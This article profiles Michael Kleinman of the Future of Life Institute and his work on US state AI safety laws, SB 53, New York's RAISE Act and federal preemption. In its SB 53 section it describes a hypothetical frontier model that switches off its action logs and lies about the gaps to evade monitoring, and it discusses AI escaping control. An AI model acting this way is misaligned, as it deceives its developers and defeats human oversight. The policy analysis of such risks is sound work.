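# Michael Kleinman's advocacy for AI safety laws at the Future of Life Institute

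## Who Michael Kleinman is and what he campaigns for

Michael Kleinman is Head of US Policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and other technologies. He works to get US states to pass AI safety laws, to stop the federal government from overriding those laws, and to win political support for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Before working on AI, he worked in human rights and, earlier, in humanitarian aid.

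### Career

Kleinman graduated from Yale and Harvard Law School. From 2015 to 2021 he sat on the advisory board of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to evidence of human rights abuses. According to HRDAG, he spent part of his early career at the aid organisation CARE, where he coordinated advocacy in Afghanistan, then policy and advocacy in Sudan and South Sudan, and advised on advocacy across East and Central Africa. He also worked in Iraq as program operations officer for another aid group, International Relief and Development.

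He moved from aid work to Humanity United, a foundation in the Omidyar Group of philanthropies, where he was a director of investments and oversaw grants in West Africa, according to Amnesty International USA's biography *Michael Kleinman*. He then founded and ran Orange Door Research, which collected survey data in countries affected by conflict for clients including the United Nations and the World Bank.

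By the summer of 2020, Kleinman was director of Amnesty International's Silicon Valley Initiative. By February 2023 he was also Senior Director of Technology and Human Rights at Amnesty International USA, though some of its press releases that year still used his older title. Hayles writes in *Tech, Human Rights, and the Ethical Challenges of AI*, a March 2024 write-up of a podcast interview with Kleinman, that in this job he led the American section's technology team, advised the wider Amnesty movement on emerging technology, and was its main contact with large companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft.

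Kleinman next worked on the AI policy team at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and then moved to FLI, according to the Future of Life Institute's biography page *Michael Kleinman*. He was still at Amnesty in March 2024 and was speaking for FLI by October 2025, so he made both moves between those dates.

### His positions at Amnesty

Much of Kleinman's public comment at Amnesty was about companies that knew about a harm and did little to stop it. When Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, Kleinman complained that the company had fully carried out only one of several steps Amnesty had urged four months earlier to curb abuse of women. He said in a statement that day that Twitter had a responsibility to protect human rights "regardless of ownership" (Amnesty International USA, 2022).

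After Musk took over Twitter, Amnesty and two LGBTQ+ organisations surveyed 11 advocacy groups and nine prominent activists. Amnesty International USA's *Hateful and Abusive Speech Towards LGBTQ+ Community Surging on Twitter* (2023) reported that 60% had seen more abuse since the takeover and 40% had seen no change. Of the nine respondents who had reported abuse to the company, eight said it took no action. The survey covered only 20 hand-picked accounts, most with large followings, so it cannot show how common abuse was across the platform. The organisers called it a snapshot. Kleinman used it to argue that Twitter was failing its duties under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, companies should look for the harm their business does, prevent it where they can and remedy it where they cannot.

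During the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, Amnesty called for a total ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance by police and other government agencies in the United States. The ban was to cover developing, producing and selling the technology as well as using it. In Amnesty International USA's *As global protests continue, facial recognition technology must be banned*, Kleinman argued that people join protests partly because a crowd is anonymous, so "the mere threat of surveillance" keeps some of them at home. Amnesty added that the systems recognise some faces less accurately than others, depending on skin colour, ethnicity and gender. A year later, in a letter to the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, Lin and Kleinman (2021) proposed a wider ban that would also have covered private companies and any use of the technology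 to identify people.

He treated the companies' collection of personal data as part of the same problem. In 2022, as the Supreme Court prepared to end the constitutional right to abortion, campaigners warned that prosecutors could use location records to find women who had visited clinics. Kleinman told Common Dreams (2022), a progressive news site, that Google's "surveillance capitalism business model" had long undermined privacy and that others could now use the data it gathered as a weapon. After the ruling, in a second statement from Amnesty International USA (2022), he spoke of the "sweeping and unaccountable power" of large technology companies. The remedies in that statement were all steps for the companies and data brokers to take themselves. For example, social media firms were to audit the data they held and declare that they would refuse police requests about abortion.

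In 2023 Kleinman turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On 30 May that year more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kleinman and his colleague Eliza Campbell responded in an opinion piece for Al Jazeera, which Amnesty International also published as *Global* (2023). They saw a "brutal double irony" in the fact that the people giving the warning had built the technology and had the power to make it safe. They left aside whether extinction was a real possibility and focused on documented harms, such as racial and gender bias in early versions of ChatGPT. They also pointed to the precedent of social media and spyware, citing Meta's role in the 2017 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. They called for human rights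 due diligence, in which a company looks for the damage its product may do, discloses it and repairs it. They wanted companies to consult the communities most likely to suffer and, "in the absence of regulation", human rights groups to investigate the tools themselves.

Kleinman had evidence that companies seldom did this unprompted. In 2021 Amnesty examined 53 of the world's largest venture capital firms and start-up accelerators. It found one that potentially had adequate due diligence and no sign of any such policy at 44 others. Kleinman attributed this to "a lack of will" in Vice's *Venture Capitalists Don't Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*. He expected change to come from the pension funds and university endowments whose money the firms invest. In December 2023, Amnesty International USA's *Venture Capital Firms Funding Generative Artificial Intelligence* reported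 on a second survey, of 12 leading investors in generative AI. Only one said that it checked for human rights problems before investing.

He raised similar worries about AI in the March 2024 podcast interview: biased training data, disinformation, automated surveillance, and people's growing reliance on AI assistants whose biases they do not understand. He also thought trade-offs were unavoidable, saying that no one can design a technology that "does exactly what we want it to do without any negative consequences". Hayles adds that Amnesty was by then pressing for effective regulation and cited the European Union's AI Act as a good example.

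### The Future of Life Institute

FLI began in 2014. Its president and co-founder, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told US senators in a statement that its purpose is to realise the benefits of emerging technologies while minimising "their potential for catastrophic harm". It works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, makes grants, and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It calls itself the oldest and largest AI think tank in the world, though much of its work is open campaigning.

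In 2017 FLI organised the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines that thousands of people in AI research and industry signed. Its best-known action is a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree quickly. The companies carried on and no government intervened, but the letter brought the idea of a deliberate halt into ordinary political debate. FLI has since used stronger language. A summary of its position on its *Past volunteers* page says that companies are developing the most advanced AI "in an unsafe and unaccountable manner", and FLI opposes any AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including by concentrating power.

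The head of US policy turns such positions into requests that a legislator can act on. FLI promotes AI legislation "at state and federal levels", according to its *Policy and Research*, and bases its American policy work in Washington and California. The job already involved state legislatures before Kleinman arrived. In 2022, FLI wanted its director of US policy to start with California's, while also briefing federal officials and managing outside advocates. The policy team also writes papers. In July 2026, it published one on holding AI companies liable for catastrophic harm and another on a proposed "Safe AI for Kids Act". Kleinman's own most visible output is short public statements on new laws, White House proposals and elections.

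Kleinman has distrusted corporate self-regulation since his time at Amnesty. In his *Statement* (2026) on the November midterm elections, he says AI companies "peddle companions for children" and force data centers on communities that do not want them, when they could have built tools that improve people's lives. He and Campbell also complained in their 2023 article that the companies able to make AI beneficial were choosing not to.

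Kleinman has called for binding rules less consistently. Amnesty, his employer at the time, proposed bans on facial recognition that would have needed legislation, and it backed the EU's AI Act. But in those years he mostly asked companies to act voluntarily under principles that no court enforces, and relied on investors and public opinion to put pressure on them. At FLI he mainly addresses legislators. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025) he welcomed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He compared it with the safeguards that already apply to medicines, aircraft and "your local sandwich shop".

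The newest issue Kleinman works on is loss of control, the prospect that people will build AI systems they can no longer correct or shut down. *Control Inversion*, a study by FLI's Anthony Aguirre, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to whoever built them. The due diligence Kleinman recommended in 2023 is poorly suited to this danger because it assumes that a company can find a harm, disclose it and make amends, and nobody could make amends for a system that had escaped control. FLI therefore wants to prohibit superintelligence before anyone builds it, and publicly called for this in its Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. Kleinman was already familiar with calls to ban a technology's development from the facial recognition campaign. That campaign responded to abuses that police forces were already committing, while the case against superintelligence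 rests on a forecast about machines that companies are still trying to build.

Kleinman does not always lead with that forecast in public. In his remarks on SB 53 and on the midterms, he mentions children, jobs and communities but does not use the word "superintelligence". His midterms statement refers to a "pro-human movement", a term echoed in the title of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. FLI endorsed the declaration alongside trade unions, Christian organisations and the Institute for Family Studies, groups with many reasons of their own to want AI regulated.

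### State law, federal law and preemption

Two of Kleinman's three tasks depend on how the United States divides the power to make law. States have a general power to legislate for public health and safety. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but its power to regulate trade between states is broad enough to cover almost anything an AI company does. Both can therefore regulate the same company, and where their laws conflict, the Constitution gives priority to federal law. Lawyers call this preemption.

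State and federal laws can conflict in several ways. Suppose a state orders every frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, to publish its safety plan. (Each law sets its own threshold, commonly based on the amount of computing used to train a model.) If a federal statute ordered the same company to keep the plan secret, the company could not obey both laws, and the state law would give way. If the federal statute only required the company to send its plan to an agency, the company could obey both. A court would then have to ask whether Congress meant the federal duty to be the only one, or whether the state law interfered with what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress can spare the courts that question by stating in the statute which state laws it displaces.

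How much state law a federal law displaces is a political choice. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may set a higher one, and many do. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, by contrast, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Congress can also override state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A moratorium does this temporarily, and in the AI debate it means barring states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years. Congress can later extend such a ban. In 1998 it blocked new state taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

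Kleinman attributes the states' early lead on AI to the absence of federal law. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against an attempt to stop states from acting, he said that until strong federal standards exist, states of both parties "will have no choice but to continue filling the void". That wording leaves open whether a strong federal standard should be a floor, with states free to go further, or a ceiling.

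The history of technology law mostly supports his view of the timing. California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people when their personal data is stolen in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one, while Congress never passed a general equivalent. Local governments acted first on facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and the Massachusetts towns of Somerville and Brookline restricted its use by police, as Amnesty International (2020) noted when it called for a ban. Procedure helps explain the pattern, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, whereas in most states one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature and can pass a law without the other. California has a further advantage in AI because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

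## The case for state AI safety laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Four days later, Kleinman published a three-paragraph statement arguing for state legislation. He argued that AI companies should have to follow basic safety rules, as companies in other industries already do, and that most voters in both parties want such rules. He added that states have to write them for now because Congress has not.

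Kleinman's argument makes state law the second-best option. His main reason for state action would no longer apply if Congress passed a strong law, and he did not suggest that the states would regulate AI better than Congress. He also treated SB 53 as a start, warning that "more work remains".

His prediction that "both blue and red states" would act has proved partly right. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Democrats govern all three. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that lawmakers elsewhere have mostly turned to narrower subjects, such as how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI. The boldest Republican move has come from Florida's attorney general, who, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate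 AI technology?* (2026), wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe.

Kleinman did not claim any part in passing SB 53. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, but not FLI, as the bill's sources, meaning the groups that put it forward.

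### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has most of the bill's duties.

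Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Although Kleinman's statement mentions children and jobs, SB 53 has no rules on companion chatbots or layoffs. It is much closer to FLI's worry about loss of control.

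A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish any major change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model it releases, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may black out trade secrets and security details. Because companies increasingly use powerful models in-house before selling them, the law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

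The company chooses what goes into the framework. It must describe its danger thresholds, for example, but can set them where it likes. Once it publishes the framework, breaking it violates state law. This partly addresses Kleinman's old complaint about voluntary promises, since the attorney general can now enforce them, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An employer may not silence or punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports. If a worker sues and shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must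 prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Other employees can rely only on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that breaks the rules on publishing, reporting or honesty, or ignores its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in this class, the maximum penalty for one violation is just under 0.2% of annual revenue.

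Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses a new frontier model to write its own software. On 1 March, its engineers discover that the model has been switching off the logs that record its actions and giving false explanations for the gaps. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", one of which is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it meets those conditions.

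If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it has until 16 March, 15 days after the discovery, to send the Office of Emergency Services a short report. If the engineers find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The office reviews the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public will not see them, but anonymised totals will appear in an annual report starting in 2027. If the managers conceal the incident, a safety employee can report it to the attorney general, who can sue.

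The state can never order the company to switch the model off. The company could even release the model to the public on 2 March, as long as it published the required summary and its own framework allowed the release. No agency approves a model before release or can block it afterwards. The company also does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody suffers an injury or other catastrophic harm.

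### The comparison with other industries

Kleinman said that SB 53 had begun to give AI "the same safeguards" as medicines, aircraft and sandwich shops. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and works. A manufacturer cannot deliver a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. A sandwich shop usually needs a health permit, and an inspector can close it. In all three cases an official can refuse permission, but SB 53 gives no official that power. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Kleinman's comparison therefore supports a much stronger law than SB 53, the law he was praising.

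His claim is easier to defend because he says "begun." American drug regulation also started with something closer to disclosure, since the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly policed labels and purity. Congress waited until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, to require manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The American Enterprise Institute argues for starting with transparency for a different reason, which is that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

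California may now be moving past that stage. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to undergo annual outside audits. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he proposed giving the state emergency power to shut AI systems down. His proposal also includes baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If adopted, these powers would let California refuse an AI company permission to proceed, as regulators of drugs and aircraft can.

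### The RAISE Act

New York came close to a stricter law in 2025. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly with a master's degree in computer science, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores told Tech Brew, in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), that he sent the first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and revised the bill several times in response to comments. The legislature passed it in June 2025.

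Like SB 53, the RAISE Act was mainly a transparency bill, but it required more of what went into safety plans. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, a plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". If a company's own tests showed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the company could not release it. This clause came closest to the rules for drugs and aircraft, though the company would still have done the testing itself.

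Technology lobbyists fought the bill. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in the state that year. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other New York bills.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul used this power in December 2025 to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Her version dropped the release ban and, The American Prospect reported, also lengthened the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days and cut the fines. An anonymous source complained to Transformer, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the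 RAISE Act*, that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

Over the next ten days the sponsors won back some of their terms, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In a memorandum she criticised the original version for imposing broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

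| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

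The final law is still tougher than California's in some respects. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours begin when a company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will enforce the law and can add reporting requirements without a new statute. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York. This resembles licensing, but the office cannot refuse a developer because its model is unsafe. The act also lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections.

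Kleinman appears to have published no testimony, letter or comment on the RAISE Act or any other state bill except SB 53. There is no public record of what he did in New York, if anything.

### Objections from industry

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and the AI Alliance, which represents developers of open-source AI, criticized the original version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul's rewrite later removed some of what they disliked.

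NetChoice's main objection was that the bill would blame AI developers for what their users did. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, compared an AI developer to a carmaker, whom nobody holds responsible when a driver speeds. He added that no company can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose tool, so a duty to prevent "unreasonable risk" would leave developers guessing what the law required. The carmaker comparison is weaker than it looks, since carmakers must meet safety standards before they sell a car. The objection about vagueness was stronger, and Hochul made a similar one. It matters less for the final law, which fines companies for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own plans, not for crimes their users commit.

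The AI Alliance (2025) was most worried about models that anyone can download and alter. Their publishers cannot monitor how people use them or take them back, so the Alliance argued that a duty to prevent misuse would effectively ban large open models in New York and hurt startups that depend on free models. The sponsors replied that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, took this as proof that such safeguards were workable. The signatures were good evidence about companies that keep their models on their own servers, but a weaker answer to the AI Alliance, because Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open models, had refused to sign.

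The AI Alliance also called computing power a bad measure of danger, since smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. The objection still applies, because both final laws use the 10²⁶ threshold. To address this, California has its Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions every year. The revenue test leaves out some developers of large models. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training such models without selling anything. The original RAISE Act would have covered such a developer in full, but the final laws give it only the lighter duties, which is awkward for a campaign against superintelligence.

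Hedger's free speech objection still applies to the rewritten bill. He cited a 2024 federal appeals court ruling that a state compels speech when it requires businesses to give opinions on the possible harms of their websites, and argued that forcing AI companies to describe how they reduce risk does the same. This objection is strongest against disclosure requirements, which New York kept when it dropped the release ban.

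The AI Alliance doubted that the paperwork would make anyone safer and predicted that it would distract companies from real safety work. Bores answered that companies had made safety promises to the White House in 2023 and then released models without the proper checks. He told Transformer that a legal duty would be "a countervailing force" to the temptation to cut corners. He considered the burden small because a company only had to design its own safety plan and follow it. But a light duty also limits how much protection a law can offer, and neither law has been in force long enough to settle the dispute.

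NetChoice wanted federal rules instead, to avoid a patchwork of state ones. The sponsors mostly shared this concern. Bores told Tech Brew that fifty permanently different sets of rules would be bad, and that states should try out laws so that Congress could later choose the best. Like Kleinman, he would have preferred a national law, but he told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists". The final act has already eased the problem for companies by copying California. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed it as a step towards consistent rules "in the absence of federal action".

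## The fight against federal preemption

Between May 2025 and June 2026, members of Congress and the White House tried five times to override state AI laws. The first four attempts offered little or nothing to replace the state rules, and Kleinman's published objections are mostly about that.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a clause that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Future of Life Institute said the clause gave large technology companies "a free pass for the next decade." The bill went through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, pointed out that any later attempt outside the budget process would probably need 60 Senate votes.

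Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so it would count as a budget measure. Then Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Kleinman has used this vote as evidence that preemption is deeply unpopular, but it is weaker evidence than the margin suggests. The clause would have suspended state laws without creating a federal standard, so the vote did not test whether senators would accept preemption as part of a national law. Blackburn herself wanted such a law. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) quotes her as saying that states must stay free to act until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" such as her Kids Online Safety Act. Once she had withdrawn, the ban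 was likely to fail anyway, and its supporters lost little by voting with the majority, as even its main champion, Ted Cruz of Texas, did.

### The defense bill and Kleinman's TIME article

In November 2025, supporters of preemption tried again, this time by adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. A member who opposed an AI clause in the NDAA would have had to vote against the whole bill to stop the clause. Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, circulated possible wording with White House support, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

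Kleinman responded on 22 November with an article in TIME, *Banning AI Regulation Will Endanger American Kids* (2025), which is his fullest published argument against preemption. He made three objections:

- A ban would stop states from protecting children, communities and jobs while Congress did nothing to protect them itself.
- It would defy voters, since more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted robust AI regulation.
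- Neither chamber had debated the provision, and members would have about a week to consider it. He added that using the defense bill this way put troops at risk.

The objection about procedure is the hardest to dispute, because even someone who wanted a national AI law could accept it. The polling figure is less useful, because people who want AI regulated may not mind whether a state or Congress does it. Kleinman also wrote that the provision would ban "almost all" state regulation of AI, but its supporters had not published a text, and The Daily Signal reported that the precise language was unknown. He was therefore predicting its scope, presumably from the earlier moratorium.

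His evidence of harm was about children. Leaked policy documents from Meta, his former employer, had permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children. At least seven families were suing over ChatGPT's alleged role in their children's deaths. A toy bear called Kumma, which used OpenAI's technology, had gone off sale after it gave advice on sex positions and where to buy knives.

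Kleinman concluded that AI companies could endanger people with "total impunity". His own example of the lawsuits shows that this was too strong. General laws on negligence, product liability and consumer protection already applied to AI companies. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) cites this case. In May 2025 President Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including those made with AI. However, no federal law required companies to test chatbots before children used them. Lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, and a settlement sets no precedent for later cases.

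His choice of examples also made his argument easier for opponents to answer. A federal law that exempted state child safety rules would address most of the evidence in the article but could still preempt SB 53, which has no rules on companion chatbots.

The final text of the defense bill came out on 7 December without the AI provision. Demand Progress and its fellow signatories credit state legislators, attorneys general and the public with forcing Congress to drop it. There is no public evidence that Kleinman's article changed any votes.

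### The case for one national rule

In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state systems (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The best argument for one standard begins with the expense of building a separate version of a model for each state. A developer that trains one model and sells it across the country may therefore follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which gives California's legislators power over people who cannot vote for them. Start-ups also find it harder than large companies to pay lawyers to track differing rules. Some of the gravest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are matters of national security, where federal agencies have intelligence that states lack.

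Think tanks that favour lighter regulation warn against a patchwork of state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues from experience with earlier digital technologies that such a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, applies the argument to harms that Kleinman cites. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and she warns that the resulting mix of laws could complicate compliance without protecting children well.

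Kleinman wrote that the argument against a patchwork of differing state laws "could merit consideration" if there were any federal law on AI, but that without one, a ban on state laws would give the companies a free pass. This is a good argument against a moratorium, but it does not answer a supporter of preemption who offers a serious federal law in exchange.

How bad the patchwork is depends on the subject. It was still small for frontier models in 2026, when only three states had passed laws on them and New York had deliberately copied most of California's. A developer can meet both states' incident-reporting deadlines by following New York's shorter one. Chatbots support Ambrose's side better because so many states are writing rules at once, though many of those bills will never pass.

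Kleinman also dismissed the fear that regulation would chill innovation, saying it had "no basis in experience". He repeated his comparison with airlines, drug companies and sandwich shops, and added that American innovation is still enviable. His examples show that regulated industries can innovate, but not that regulation has no drawbacks. Drug trials take years, and patients wait for the results. Two of the three examples also support the case for preemption, because federal agencies, not the states, certify airliners and approve new medicines. They suggest that a strong national regulator can work well, which would be a reason to replace state laws if Congress created one.

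### The executive order and the dispute in Utah

On 11 December 2025, four days after the defense bill appeared without preemption, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, so this one pressured states indirectly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

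The order has had mixed results. By late November 2026, the task force's work had not led to a court ruling on whether federal policy overrides state AI laws. But Colorado, the only state the order named, had weakened its AI Act, a 2024 law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado had already postponed the original act. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

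The order also directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare some state laws, including those on child safety. Two months later, the White House opposed a Utah bill that dealt partly with children, and KUER (2026), a public radio station in Utah, pointed out this exception.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had written the bill, HB 286, which resembled SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. Unlike SB 53, HB 286 also required a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users if children could foreseeably reach it.

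The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill but had not proposed any changes. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

In a March 2026 statement, Kleinman accused David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, of having "tried to block commonsense child safety legislation" in Utah. Taylor Jones of FLI, who wrote the introduction to the statement, said that Sacks had been "directly involved".

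The documents confirm that the White House opposed the bill, but not that Sacks himself did. The memo came from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs and names no official, and Axios' source described talks with a White House official without identifying him. The article names Sacks as a critic of California's law and raises the question of how hard he and the administration will push back against other states, but it does not connect him to the memo or the talks. Other opponents of preemption blamed him too. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the memo "more proof that Sacks will steamroll any law" in the industry's way, and supporters of the bill put up billboards about Sacks in Salt Lake City, as Axios reported in *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), Sacks was in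 charge of AI policy and had urged Trump to sign the December order, so their suspicion was reasonable.

HB 286 can fairly be called child safety legislation, but most of its duties concerned frontier models in general. An unnamed White House official told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children. The bill's sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them. If those concerns were about the frontier rules, officials could have asked Fiefia to cut those rules and keep the child protection plan. Instead, they called the whole bill unfixable, which gave Kleinman good reason to doubt that an exception for child safety would protect much.

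Fiefia opposed the White House and still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, winning 69.5% of the vote.

### Kleinman's condition for a federal law

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the recommendations that the December order had called for. It asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. Jones described this as asking Congress to write the moratorium into law.

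Kleinman's own statement was more careful. He rejected any framework that combined preemption with a lack of "meaningful guardrails", and called the proposal a "handout to Big Tech". His condition leaves room for a federal law that overrides the states but also regulates the companies well. In the TIME article, he had likewise said that Congress could develop "a well-balanced federal standard" through its normal procedures. Across the two texts, he asked for an open debate and real protections, but did not say that states must always be free to go further than Congress.

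He did not say which protections would be enough. Three months later, two members of Congress published a bill that made the answer important.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the full 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This avoided the secrecy Kleinman had objected to in the defense bill.

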